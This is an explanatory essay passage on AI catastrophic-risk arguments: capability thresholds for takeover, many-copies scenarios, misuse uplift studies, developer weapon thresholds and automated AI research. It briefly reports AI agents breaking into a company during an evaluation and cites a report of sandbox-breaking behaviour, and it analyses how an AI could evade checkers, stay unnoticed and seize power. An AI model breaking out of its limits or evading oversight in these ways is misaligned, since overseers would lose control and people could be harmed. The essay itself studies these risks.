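Surpassing humans could mean surpassing the best individual, an institution or a state. The world's best hacker, acting alone, can do a great deal of damage but can't take over a country. Similarly, Carlsmith argues that an AI system that outperforms the best individual workers, even by a lot, doesn't necessarily outperform the best organisations with the best technology, which may include AI systems that people still control.

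The most extreme case is what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* defines this as a position strong enough to allow complete world domination. Whether a technology provides that advantage depends on the opposition, so one that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry also notes that domination may be much harder than destruction, because it may require safety from future attacks. An AI system that released a deadly pathogen, and then stopped working when the power stations failed, would have caused a catastrophe without achieving domination.

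People could lose power to many competing AI systems even if no single system takes over. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees have almost no power compared with humans, although no single person or institution rules the world.

Smaller goals require much less ability. Suppose a company's software has 200 possible weaknesses, and its security staff have a 99 per cent chance of fixing each one. The chance that at least one remains unfixed is 87 per cent (1 − 0.99^200). An intruder who finds it can get in without being better at security than the staff. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, although nobody had shown they were better than top human hackers.

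An AI intruder needs to succeed only once to break in, but to stay hidden afterwards it must go unnoticed at every step. Suppose a plan to gain power takes 20 steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of going unnoticed. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them go unnoticed is only 36 per cent (0.95^20). These figures are invented, but they show why a system could be capable of serious harm and still be far from able to take over.

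| What the AI system does | Who stands in its way | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gets harmful work approved | The people who check that work | A fault that they miss |
| Breaks into a company | The company's security staff and software | One open weakness |
| Keeps stolen money and computers after discovery | Companies, police and perhaps a state | Enough skill and resources to withstand a long response |
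| Permanently takes power from humanity | States, and any AI systems on their side | A lasting advantage over organised opposition, perhaps shared among many AI systems |

Skill can make up for a lack of resources, but only to some extent. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that Carlsen would probably still beat an ordinary player after giving up a rook. The larger the gap in skill, the more pieces he could give up. But a handicap can also outweigh greater skill, as when Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo with two extra stones. In a conflict with an AI system, states would start out with armies, courts and control of the electricity supply, so the system might need a very large lead in skill to overcome them all.

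The weaker side can also win by finding a mistake that the stronger side keeps making, as the ring attack on KataGo showed. An AI system could exploit such a weakness in a human institution without being more capable than the institution overall. People could also exploit one in an AI system if they found it in time.

An AI system may not have to take resources by force, because people may give it access to them. Carlsmith imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees much more intelligent than people. The chimpanzees are willing to design vaccines, win elections for their clients and devise military strategies in return for food and entertainment, but they would seize power if it got them more of either. The offer is so good that someone would soon accept it, and anyone who refused would fall behind. The chimpanzees would gain influence because their work was useful, without having to defeat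 any government. Similarly, an AI system needs only to be better value than the alternative for a company to hand it tasks.

Weaker AI systems may try to take over and fail before stronger ones succeed, which would alert people to the danger. Carlsmith calls such failures warning shots and thinks they are likely if the problem is real, but he doubts that they will be enough to prevent a takeover. People may fix the behaviour they saw without fixing the aims that led to it. More capable systems will also be better at judging which attempts would fail, so incidents may become rarer while the danger remains. And some developers may carry on despite the warnings, as emitters of carbon dioxide have done for decades.

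### Many copies of an expert-level system

AI systems might also become powerful because many copies can run at once. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes a model whose developers could run millions of copies on the same computers that trained it. Each copy would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

At the lower end of that range, one million copies running all year at ten times human speed would do the equivalent of 87.6 billion hours of work at a human pace. That is as much as about 44 million people would do working 2,000 hours a year each, and Germany's whole workforce is close to that size. Even if each copy were only as good as the average expert, with S(a) equal to S_mean, together they could do more work than any company in the world.

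*A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky works, argues that a hundred agents have the same practical consequences as a single agent if they appear from outside to pursue their goals coherently. By this reasoning, it matters little whether we call a million copies of an AI system one system or a million, and people should compare the copies as a group with human institutions.

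A million copies of one model differ from a million experts because the copies start with the same knowledge and are likely to make many of the same mistakes. If one copy can't solve a problem because it lacks the necessary idea, the others may all fail too. GPT‑6 Astra's 172 failures on the harder Erdős problems show how little repetition can achieve. Different training or information for each copy would help, but someone would have to provide it.

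Some work also can't go faster with more copies of the model, such as an experiment in which cells must grow for six weeks. Amodei accepts that the physical world may limit the model's speed. Carlsmith adds that developing new technology may require laboratories, workers and infrastructure that other people would notice. Computer-chip factories, for example, cost billions of dollars.

To take over through sheer numbers, the copies would also have to work together and keep running after people discovered the attempt. A million copies pose little threat to the company running them if an engineer can switch them all off. They would also have less of an advantage if governments still controlled millions of copies of other systems.

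The takeover argument doesn't strictly require a system that beats every individual, because many expert-level copies might be enough. But an argument based on numbers needs evidence of how many copies there would be, who would control their computers and whether they would cooperate, and test scores don't provide it.

### Yudkowsky's thresholds

Yudkowsky defines eight levels of AI ability relative to the people who program or operate the system. For most levels, Arbital gives a rough example and describes the problem that begins there.

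| Level | Meaning and example | What begins at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | Can't do anything its operators can't do (chess computers against a master, 1966) | Nothing yet. No tactic should surprise the operators |
| Infrahuman | Weaker overall but with some surprising moves (chess, 1986) | A tactic may surprise the operators, though the overall results won't |
| Par-human | Sometimes wins and sometimes loses (a home chess computer against a strong amateur, 1991) | People can't count on winning a contest, or on barriers that only stop someone of human ability |
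| High-human | As good as exceptionally competent people (chess just before 1996) | The system will probably see a strategy that a person sees |
| Superhuman | Always wins (chess, 2006) | People can't foresee everything it might do, and it may do things that were too hard for them |
| Efficient | Human advice adds nothing (chess around 2016) | The system sees every opportunity that a person sees |
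| Strongly superhuman | Far better than people, or wins in ways they don't understand (computers at arithmetic) | It may act faster than people can react, or win from a much worse starting position |
| Optimal | Perfect play (draughts, 2007) | No particular danger, but it sets the limit on what any system can do |

The levels don't always come in this order. People can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so an optimal player of that game is not superhuman.

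The levels fit the oversight argument well because they are relative to the operators. The first difficulty comes at the infrahuman level, where a system is still worse than its operators but can do something they hadn't thought of. If their safety checks cover only what they thought of, the system may get past those checks.

The takeover argument begins to matter at the par-human level, where people can no longer rely on defeating the AI system. Yudkowsky thinks something has already gone wrong by then, since people shouldn't design a system that they have to defeat. The strongly superhuman level is the most relevant to the hardest version of the argument, in which a system with few resources defeats several states. Efficiency is not obviously the turning point for either argument.

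### The dispute over efficiency

An efficient agent, in Yudkowsky's sense, makes no error that people can systematically predict. A commenter on Arbital's page on efficiency doubts that risk arguments need to assume AI systems are efficient. The commenter argues that being efficient relative to someone means roughly being smarter than that person in every way, while discussions of AI risk usually concern systems that are smarter in some ways. When a system becomes better than people at the last few things, the commenter sees no sudden change in the safety problem or in AI's economic value, only in how hard it is for people to do anything useful. The commenter considers efficiency sufficient for many interesting results but "not a necessary condition for almost anything".

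Yudkowsky argued that corporations are not superintelligences because they make mistakes that outsiders can predict. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* accepts that they have many of the other properties that make an agent formidable. They understand the world in general, see the larger strategic picture, and can predict people's behaviour and try to deceive them. But since they consist of people, other people can usually imagine what they might do. A commenter replies that corporations can still be a useful comparison for AI, because a good way to make an organisation pursue the right aims might also work for AI systems, even if the organisation makes many mistakes.

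The commenter even thinks that assuming an AI system is smarter than people in every way makes the safety problem easier, presumably because such a system would at least understand what people want from it. A system that is brilliant at engineering but poor at understanding people could do harm by misreading its instructions.

In an answer on the page that is apparently his own, Yudkowsky defends efficiency as a useful concept. He argues that it is plausible to expect efficiency from enough intelligence, and that market prices and game-playing programs help explain it. He adds that the concept distinguishes superintelligences from weaker things such as corporations, and provides a short reply to anyone who predicts that a very capable AI will follow a plan that people can see is bad. But he concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs.

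The page goes further and says that an AI which isn't efficient in any field isn't relevant, because it couldn't even play superhuman chess. This seems to conflict with the page's own statement that a grandmaster might still find a mistake in a chess program's moves. KataGo is a clearer counterexample, since it beats every professional in even games and still loses to the ring attack. The claim is true only if "efficient" means efficient relative to an ordinary player, but a safety plan would not rely on an ordinary player.

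The commenter seems right about the two arguments. The oversight argument depends on harmful work getting past the actual checkers, and the takeover argument depends on the system having enough of an advantage to beat its actual opposition. A system could meet both conditions and still make predictable mistakes, as long as those mistakes didn't help anyone stop it.

Most of what Yudkowsky uses efficiency to argue also follows from a weaker assumption. To reject the hope that an AI won't think of a particular plan, it is enough that the AI probably will. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, in which a supposedly brilliant AI tries to exterminate humanity by lifting a city into the sky and dropping it. The book reports that GPT‑4o, when asked in December 2024 whether Ultron could have used a more effective method, listed several, including a targeted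 virus. GPT‑4o was nowhere near efficient, so the example shows that a system needs only ordinary ability to notice that a plan is foolish, though listing a better plan is very different from being able to carry it out.

The stronger conclusion that nobody could ever outwit the system does depend on efficiency. An equivalent of the ring attack would have to exploit a predictable error, and an efficient system makes none. People with greater resources might still stop such a system, because efficiency means making the best of a position, and even the best play can't win from some positions.

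### "Human-level" as a threshold

The phrase "human-level AI" is a poor name for the point at which either kind of danger begins, because it suggests a system with a human balance of abilities, which is unlikely to exist. A system that could hold a conversation as well as a person could also do arithmetic billions of times faster than a person. Arbital recommends avoiding the phrase, partly because it tends to derail discussions when someone objects that AI won't have this balance.

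Arbital also objects to using the phrase as a synonym for general intelligence. Narrow systems already match or exceed people in many fields, and a general system could be less or more capable than people. General intelligence may make a system aware of the larger strategic picture, but that awareness won't necessarily arrive when the system's overall ability equals a person's.

Carlsmith finds that people use "human-level AI" in several ways. It can mean a system that is in some general sense as intelligent as a human, or one that can do anything that an average human, the best human or any human at all can do. It can also mean a level of automation at which machines do roughly every job better and more cheaply than people. AI could reach these levels years apart, so a forecast of "human-level AI" is little help in predicting when a risk begins unless the forecaster defines the term.

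A weakness in an AI system is reassuring only if the system would need that particular ability to cause harm. Chess programs beat grandmasters long before they could explain their moves, because winning didn't require explanations. Suppose one system matches typical professionals in nine fields out of ten but can't carry out a plan that lasts more than an hour. Another is worse than them in seven fields, but it is an expert hacker, plans months ahead and understands what it would gain from more computing power. The second system is much more likely to be a threat, even though the first is much closer to human level on any average.

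## Risk arguments about misuse, automated AI research and displaced human work

Three further arguments for catastrophic risk don't depend on an AI system escaping human control. People might use AI to do enormous harm on purpose. AI might speed up AI research so much that safety work can't keep pace. Or AI might take over so much human work that people gradually lose influence over how the world is run.

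### Misuse

The misuse argument has three premises:

1. Some people want to cause mass harm but lack the skill.
2. AI systems will give some of them that skill.
3. Safeguards, such as refusing dangerous requests, won't stop all of them.

Premise 2 is about uplift, meaning how much an AI system improves a given person's chance of success. If p₀ is that chance with ordinary resources such as the internet, and p₁ is the chance with AI as well, the uplift is p₁ / p₀. Neither figure compares the AI with an expert. An AI system could help a novice by explaining what virologists know, even if it knows less than any of them. It might also be little help despite outscoring them all, if the novice can't follow its advice.

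An AI can help a novice reach existing expertise using knowledge already in the field's record, K(t), but helping an expert create a new weapon requires knowledge that isn't in that record, so the AI has to contribute something that even specialists find hard.

Whether it is more dangerous for AI to help novices or experts depends partly on how many of each are trying. Suppose that 10,000 novices each have a one-in-a-million chance of success, and 20 expert teams each have a one-in-a-thousand chance. The expected number of successes is 0.01 for the novices and 0.02 for the experts. If AI makes each novice ten times as likely to succeed and each team twice as likely, the figures rise to 0.1 and 0.04, and the novices become the larger problem. These numbers are invented, and the comparison leaves out that a new weapon could do more damage than a known one because nobody would have prepared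 for it.

### Where developers draw the line

Anthropic and OpenAI both distinguish these two kinds of help in their rules on chemical and biological weapons. The table paraphrases the thresholds in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What it lets them do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's CB-1 | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Obtain and use a known kind of weapon |
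| OpenAI's High | People with basic relevant training | Create a known threat |
| Anthropic's CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Develop a new weapon without recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists |
| OpenAI's Critical | An expert, or nobody if the AI can do everything itself | Develop a highly dangerous new threat |

CB-1 and High don't require the AI to be better than any expert. CB-2 comes close to requiring the AI to match the best individual experts, though only in one narrow field, because it has to stand in for a person whom few others could replace.

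Until a revision in May 2026, CB-2 concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but the two versions seem to set different standards, because an AI system could make a competent team much faster without being able to replace the world-leading specialist the team lacks.

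Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 as a precaution, though it admits that it is hard to be sure. It says the model hasn't reached CB-2. OpenAI has treated its leading models as High in biology since July 2025, also as a precaution. In September 2026, it placed GPT‑6 Astra at Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level.

The evidence on CB-2 includes a comparison with skilled people. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had given 57 people from the leading edge of the US labour market a test in which they analysed and designed biological sequences. Anthropic used the group's 75th percentile and its top score as thresholds for its models. Opus 5's average score passed the 75th percentile on both parts of the test. One of its eight attempts also beat the best person at predicting how the strongest sequences would perform.

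The people had spent at most two or three hours on that test, and Opus 5 did much worse on a longer job. Anthropic asked it and the more capable Mythos 5 to plan a 24-hour protein-design project and deliver 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Of two runs with an early version of Opus 5, one produced 17 designs and the other none, because the model got stuck checking its own work. Three runs are too few to prove much, but they show why a high percentile on a short test is weak evidence that a model could replace a specialist on a whole project.

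Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and again decided that the model was below the CB-2 threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes results from a trial in which people used the model to work on two research scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, and most participants said they couldn't have done it without the model in the 16 hours allowed. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how new its ideas were. thezvi agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic hasn't said what result would have changed it. The complaint is fair, because outsiders have little to check if they don't know what result would count as crossing the threshold.

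### What novices can do with AI

Computer-based biology tests suggest that AI gives novices a large uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use several AI models with novices who had only the internet. The AI users were about four times as accurate (95 per cent interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also outscored experts who had the internet but no AI on three of the four tests that both groups took.

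The comparison with the experts is less reliable than the one between the two groups of novices. Only ten people did the written tests, and they had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The AI models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting everything the models could offer. A model's own score is therefore a poor measure of uplift, even when the whole task happens on a screen.

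Laboratory work adds another obstacle. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off. Neither group was taught the laboratory methods.

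The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent), so two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

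The trial was too small for a task this hard. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures suggested a benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though not significantly, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In a pooled analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is the best available estimate of uplift in a laboratory, and it is far below the fourfold gain on a computer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

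One objection to the misuse argument is that a model may outperform experts on a written test without helping novices much in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues cite a test in which the leading model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on practical problems in their field, but in a laboratory trial, models of that generation gave novices at most a modest advantage. The main obstacle may be practical skill, which a written test doesn't measure. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

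But the trial can't rule out the argument. An uplift of 1.42 would matter if enough people were trying. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case, because both models and people's skill at using them improve. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with newer models.

The trial also provides no evidence about people who already have the practical skill. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that the people Anthropic blocked in this case were scientists. That is the company's own account, but it suggests that the threat doesn't come only from novices.

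The case for premise 3 is also uncertain. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Developers have since added stronger safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two versions. The widely available one, Fable 5.2, blocks most biological research, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos 5.2. With access restricted in this way, a model could be better than every expert and still give most would-be attackers very little uplift.

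### Automated AI research

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion required a machine that surpasses people at designing machines. The modern version starts earlier, with AI systems that only help:

1. AI systems can do much of the work of AI research.
2. More research work makes AI improve faster.
3. The improved systems do still more of the work, and progress outruns the effort to make AI safe.

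Greenblatt measures premise 1 by how much AI speeds up research labour. An acceleration of Y means AI is as useful to a company building more powerful AI as having all its employees work Y times faster. As with TED-AI, the comparison is with staff who have only the AI tools of January 2023. The measure assumes the company can spend as much on running its AI assistants as on salaries, and has around six months to adapt to them.

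Labour is only one part of research, so five times the labour doesn't mean five times the progress. Researchers also have to wait for experiments, which need computing power. If a share f of the time a project takes is waiting that AI can't shorten, and labour becomes Y times faster, then:

overall speedup = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / Y)

If half of a project's time is taken up by waiting for experiments, making the labour 5 times as fast makes the whole project only 1.67 times as fast, and even infinitely fast labour would make it only twice as fast. This calculation is a simplification, since faster researchers could redesign their work to need fewer experiments.

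### Replacing the average coder and the best researcher

The AI Futures Project divides the automation of AI research into milestones that call for different comparisons with people. The first is the automated coder, which can replace a leading AI project's whole coding staff. With 5 per cent of the project's computing power, it must get as much coding done as the human coders would without AI. A large number of copies that each code at an average level could match that combined output, so the automated coder doesn't have to be better than the best human coder.

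The next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, must also match the project's best human researcher at "research taste", which means choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The standard is S_best instead of S_mean, but only within one project.

The next stage is a superintelligent AI researcher, which has to satisfy the same gap rule as superintelligence. The AI Futures Project measures ability in standard deviations above the median, which avoids the problem of a scale with a maximum, such as exam marks that stop at 100. If the best researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median, the AI must be 9 standard deviations above it.

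Whether the second milestone matters depends on whether many average researchers can do the work of a few brilliant ones. For coding they probably can, up to a point. In the AI Futures Project's model, having 100 times as many coders has about the same effect as having coders who work ten times as fast. Adding researchers does less to make up for a lack of research taste. If a company has enough computing power for only 100 experiments a month, a million extra researchers can help it choose better experiments but can't help it run more of them.

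Suppose the true values of research ideas follow a bell curve, and let r be the correlation between a judge's ratings and those values. If the judge picks the highest-rated of N independent ideas, that idea will on average be r × m(N) standard deviations better than a typical one, where m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve.

| Ideas to choose from | m(N) | Gain with r = 0.3 | Gain with r = 0.6 |
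|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.46 | 2.92 |

When judgement is poor, producing a thousand times as many ideas adds about half a standard deviation. Doubling the accuracy of the judgement adds about twice as much, without any extra ideas. Copies of one model would gain even less from producing more ideas, because many of those ideas would overlap.

Many copies could improve the judgement itself if they all rated each idea and their errors cancelled out, as errors partly do when forecasters pool their predictions. But averaging doesn't remove the errors that the copies share, so large numbers of average researchers seem a poor substitute for the best researcher's taste as long as computing power is scarce. Such a substitute may not be needed for long, since Claude Opus 5.5 already did better overall than the best human attempts on TasteVal's clearly scored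 tasks.

Matching the best researcher still wouldn't guarantee an explosion, because ideas get harder to find as a field advances. In the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Project's model, with research fully automated and only taste improving, each doubling of research speed takes 20 per cent longer than the one before in the median case. In 38 per cent of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If each took 0.7 times as long as the last, any number of them would fit into about 3.3 times the length of the first (1 / (1 − 0.7)), and only some outside limit would stop the process. A growing supply of computing power would speed up progress in both cases.

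### Is it already happening?

The most detailed evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for 11 weeks and let it interview roughly 15 employees. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models had been improving on well-defined tasks since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Faster growth in the computing used for training didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

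If the pace rose by 90 per cent and AI caused 80 per cent of that rise, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. This assumes that the effects of the different causes add together, and METR is very unsure about the 80 per cent figure.

The estimate also depends on how one analyses the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that different methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the result to 1.4. The earlier rate may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent one look faster. The 1.9 figure comes from Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, and the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR made its judgement independently, but it relied on Anthropic's data, which outsiders can't check.

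In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model gave a much higher figure, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because a faster employee doesn't mean an equally faster company. By the formula above, a true labour acceleration of 12 would make research 1.85 times as fast if half the time were spent waiting. The employees' figure and the earlier, lower one could therefore both be right, although the match doesn't show that they are.

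Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. In September 2026 the company put the share at 26 per cent for August, compared with under 1 per cent in February. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. The index measures who does the work, not how much faster the work goes. Claude could lead a quarter of the research without speeding it up if people had to spend the time they saved checking Claude's work.

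### The threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous abilities, has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that this means doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve overall. Doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough because, by the formula, a labour acceleration of 2 raises the overall pace by only a third when half the time is spent waiting.

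In July 2026 Anthropic decided that Opus 5 was below the threshold, because it saw no sustained doubling of the pace caused by AI and because the model wasn't close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. Only the second reason compares the model with experts, since AI could double the pace without replacing anyone.

Outside reviewers were less sure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. When Mythos 5.2 came out in November, Anthropic estimated the current pace at 1.88 times the earlier one, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28. It still judged that the model didn't double the company's progress. thezvi objects that 32 of the 100 versions of the estimate reached 2 or more, so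 Anthropic couldn't be confident of this.

A day later Anthropic revised the prospectus for its planned stock market listing to say that it had met the threshold after all. Its policy applies when Anthropic observes or expects such an acceleration, and thezvi quotes the prospectus as basing the decision on what it expects from future models. So the finding of no sustained doubling describes what Anthropic had observed, and the company no longer expects that finding to hold.

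None of this required AI that beats the best researcher. METR found that people still direct the work and use AI mainly as an assistant. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. Premises 1 and 2 therefore have fairly good support even for AI well below the level of the superhuman AI researcher.

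Premise 3 is harder to support, because a single doubling of the pace is very different from continued acceleration. If the remaining work depends on taste, the pace might level off at about twice the old rate until AI matches the best researchers. METR saw no major obstacle to further acceleration over the next year but had little confidence in that conclusion. Its evidence also comes mostly from tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI is strongest. But forecasters have not predicted this pace well. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

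Whether acceleration is catastrophic also depends on whether it produces systems that can do what the takeover argument describes before anyone knows how to make them safe. AI could speed up safety research too, but probably not as much as capabilities research, because it is usually easier to test whether a model is more capable than whether it is safe.

### Displaced human work

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power and without anyone misusing one. Their argument has roughly four premises:

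1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and create.
2. AI systems will replace people in many of these roles.
3. As institutions come to depend less on people, they will have less reason to serve them.
4. Competition will make it hard for any company or country to hold back.

The comparison that matters in premise 2 is value for money. An employer who wants to get the most from a task will choose AI when:

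value of AI's work − cost of AI > value of a person's work − cost of the person

Suppose an accountant charges $600 for a report worth $1,000 to the client, who gains $400. An AI system's report is worth only $850 but costs $50, so the client gains $800. The client will choose the AI even though its work is worse than this accountant's and may be worse than the average accountant's. An AI system can therefore displace human work without satisfying either S(a) > S_mean or S(a) > S_best.

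The cost of using AI includes the cost of checking its work. If the client has to pay an expert $450 to review each report, the gain falls to $350 and the accountant keeps the job. A reliable AI system can therefore displace more people than a brilliant one whose work needs constant checking.

The argument about displaced human work requires AI to have great breadth but little depth. If an AI system replaced every accountant, it would harm accountants, but states would still need everyone else's taxes and labour. For the argument to hold, people would have to become unnecessary in most of the roles that now give them influence. In the argument about automated AI research, by contrast, excellence in one field might be enough.

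Countries that depend on oil revenue illustrate premise 3. Political scientists have long argued that a government with oil money needs less tax from its citizens and so has less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the effects to spread between institutions. People who lose their income have less influence over politics, and a government that answers to AI-run companies may write rules that favor those companies over the public. But some countries with a lot of oil, such as Norway, remain democratic, so a state doesn't always stop serving people when it no longer needs their taxes.

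### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Economists would object that people can stay employed even if AI is better at everything. As long as computing power is scarce, it makes economic sense to use AI where its advantage is greatest and leave the rest to people. Computing power could be very scarce, since under the AI Futures Project's working definition, a TED-AI may need half of all the AI computing power in the United States to do 10 per cent of the country's remote jobs. If computing needs grow in proportion to the number of jobs, a system that just met this standard could do a fifth of all remote jobs with all of that computing power, and people would still be needed for the rest.

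By this argument, jobs could survive for some time, but they might not pay well. If AI can do a day's work of the same quality for $20, few employers will pay a person much more than that. People could be fully employed at wages too low to live on, with little power to bargain for more.

AI may also help people do their jobs instead of replacing them. So far this is the case at Anthropic, where people remain in charge of research that goes almost twice as fast with AI. A worker who achieves more with AI may be worth more to an employer, but only while the person still adds something to what AI can do alone. In chess, teams of a person and an engine eventually began to lose to engines playing alone, because the person was making the team weaker.

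Income doesn't have to come from work. People could live on shares, rents or payments from the state, and they could still vote. If the law protected those rights, a society in which machines did all the work might be very pleasant. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that voting and consumer choice can also lose their influence as AI takes over the thinking behind them. A minister who has eight hours to approve 200 decisions prepared by AI can spend less than two and a half minutes on each, so she may exercise little judgment of her own. Property rights would also protect people only as long as institutions enforced them.

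The hardest objection to answer is that AI systems could look after people's interests. If everyone had a loyal AI adviser as capable as the ones governments and companies use, people might understand and influence institutions better than they do now. Because Kulveit and colleagues don't assume that AI systems have aims of their own, they have to argue that competition would reward institutions that ignored what people wanted even if the advisers were loyal. That seems plausible for companies in a fierce market or countries in an arms race, but less plausible where voters can still change the rules and their advisers warn them early enough to do so.
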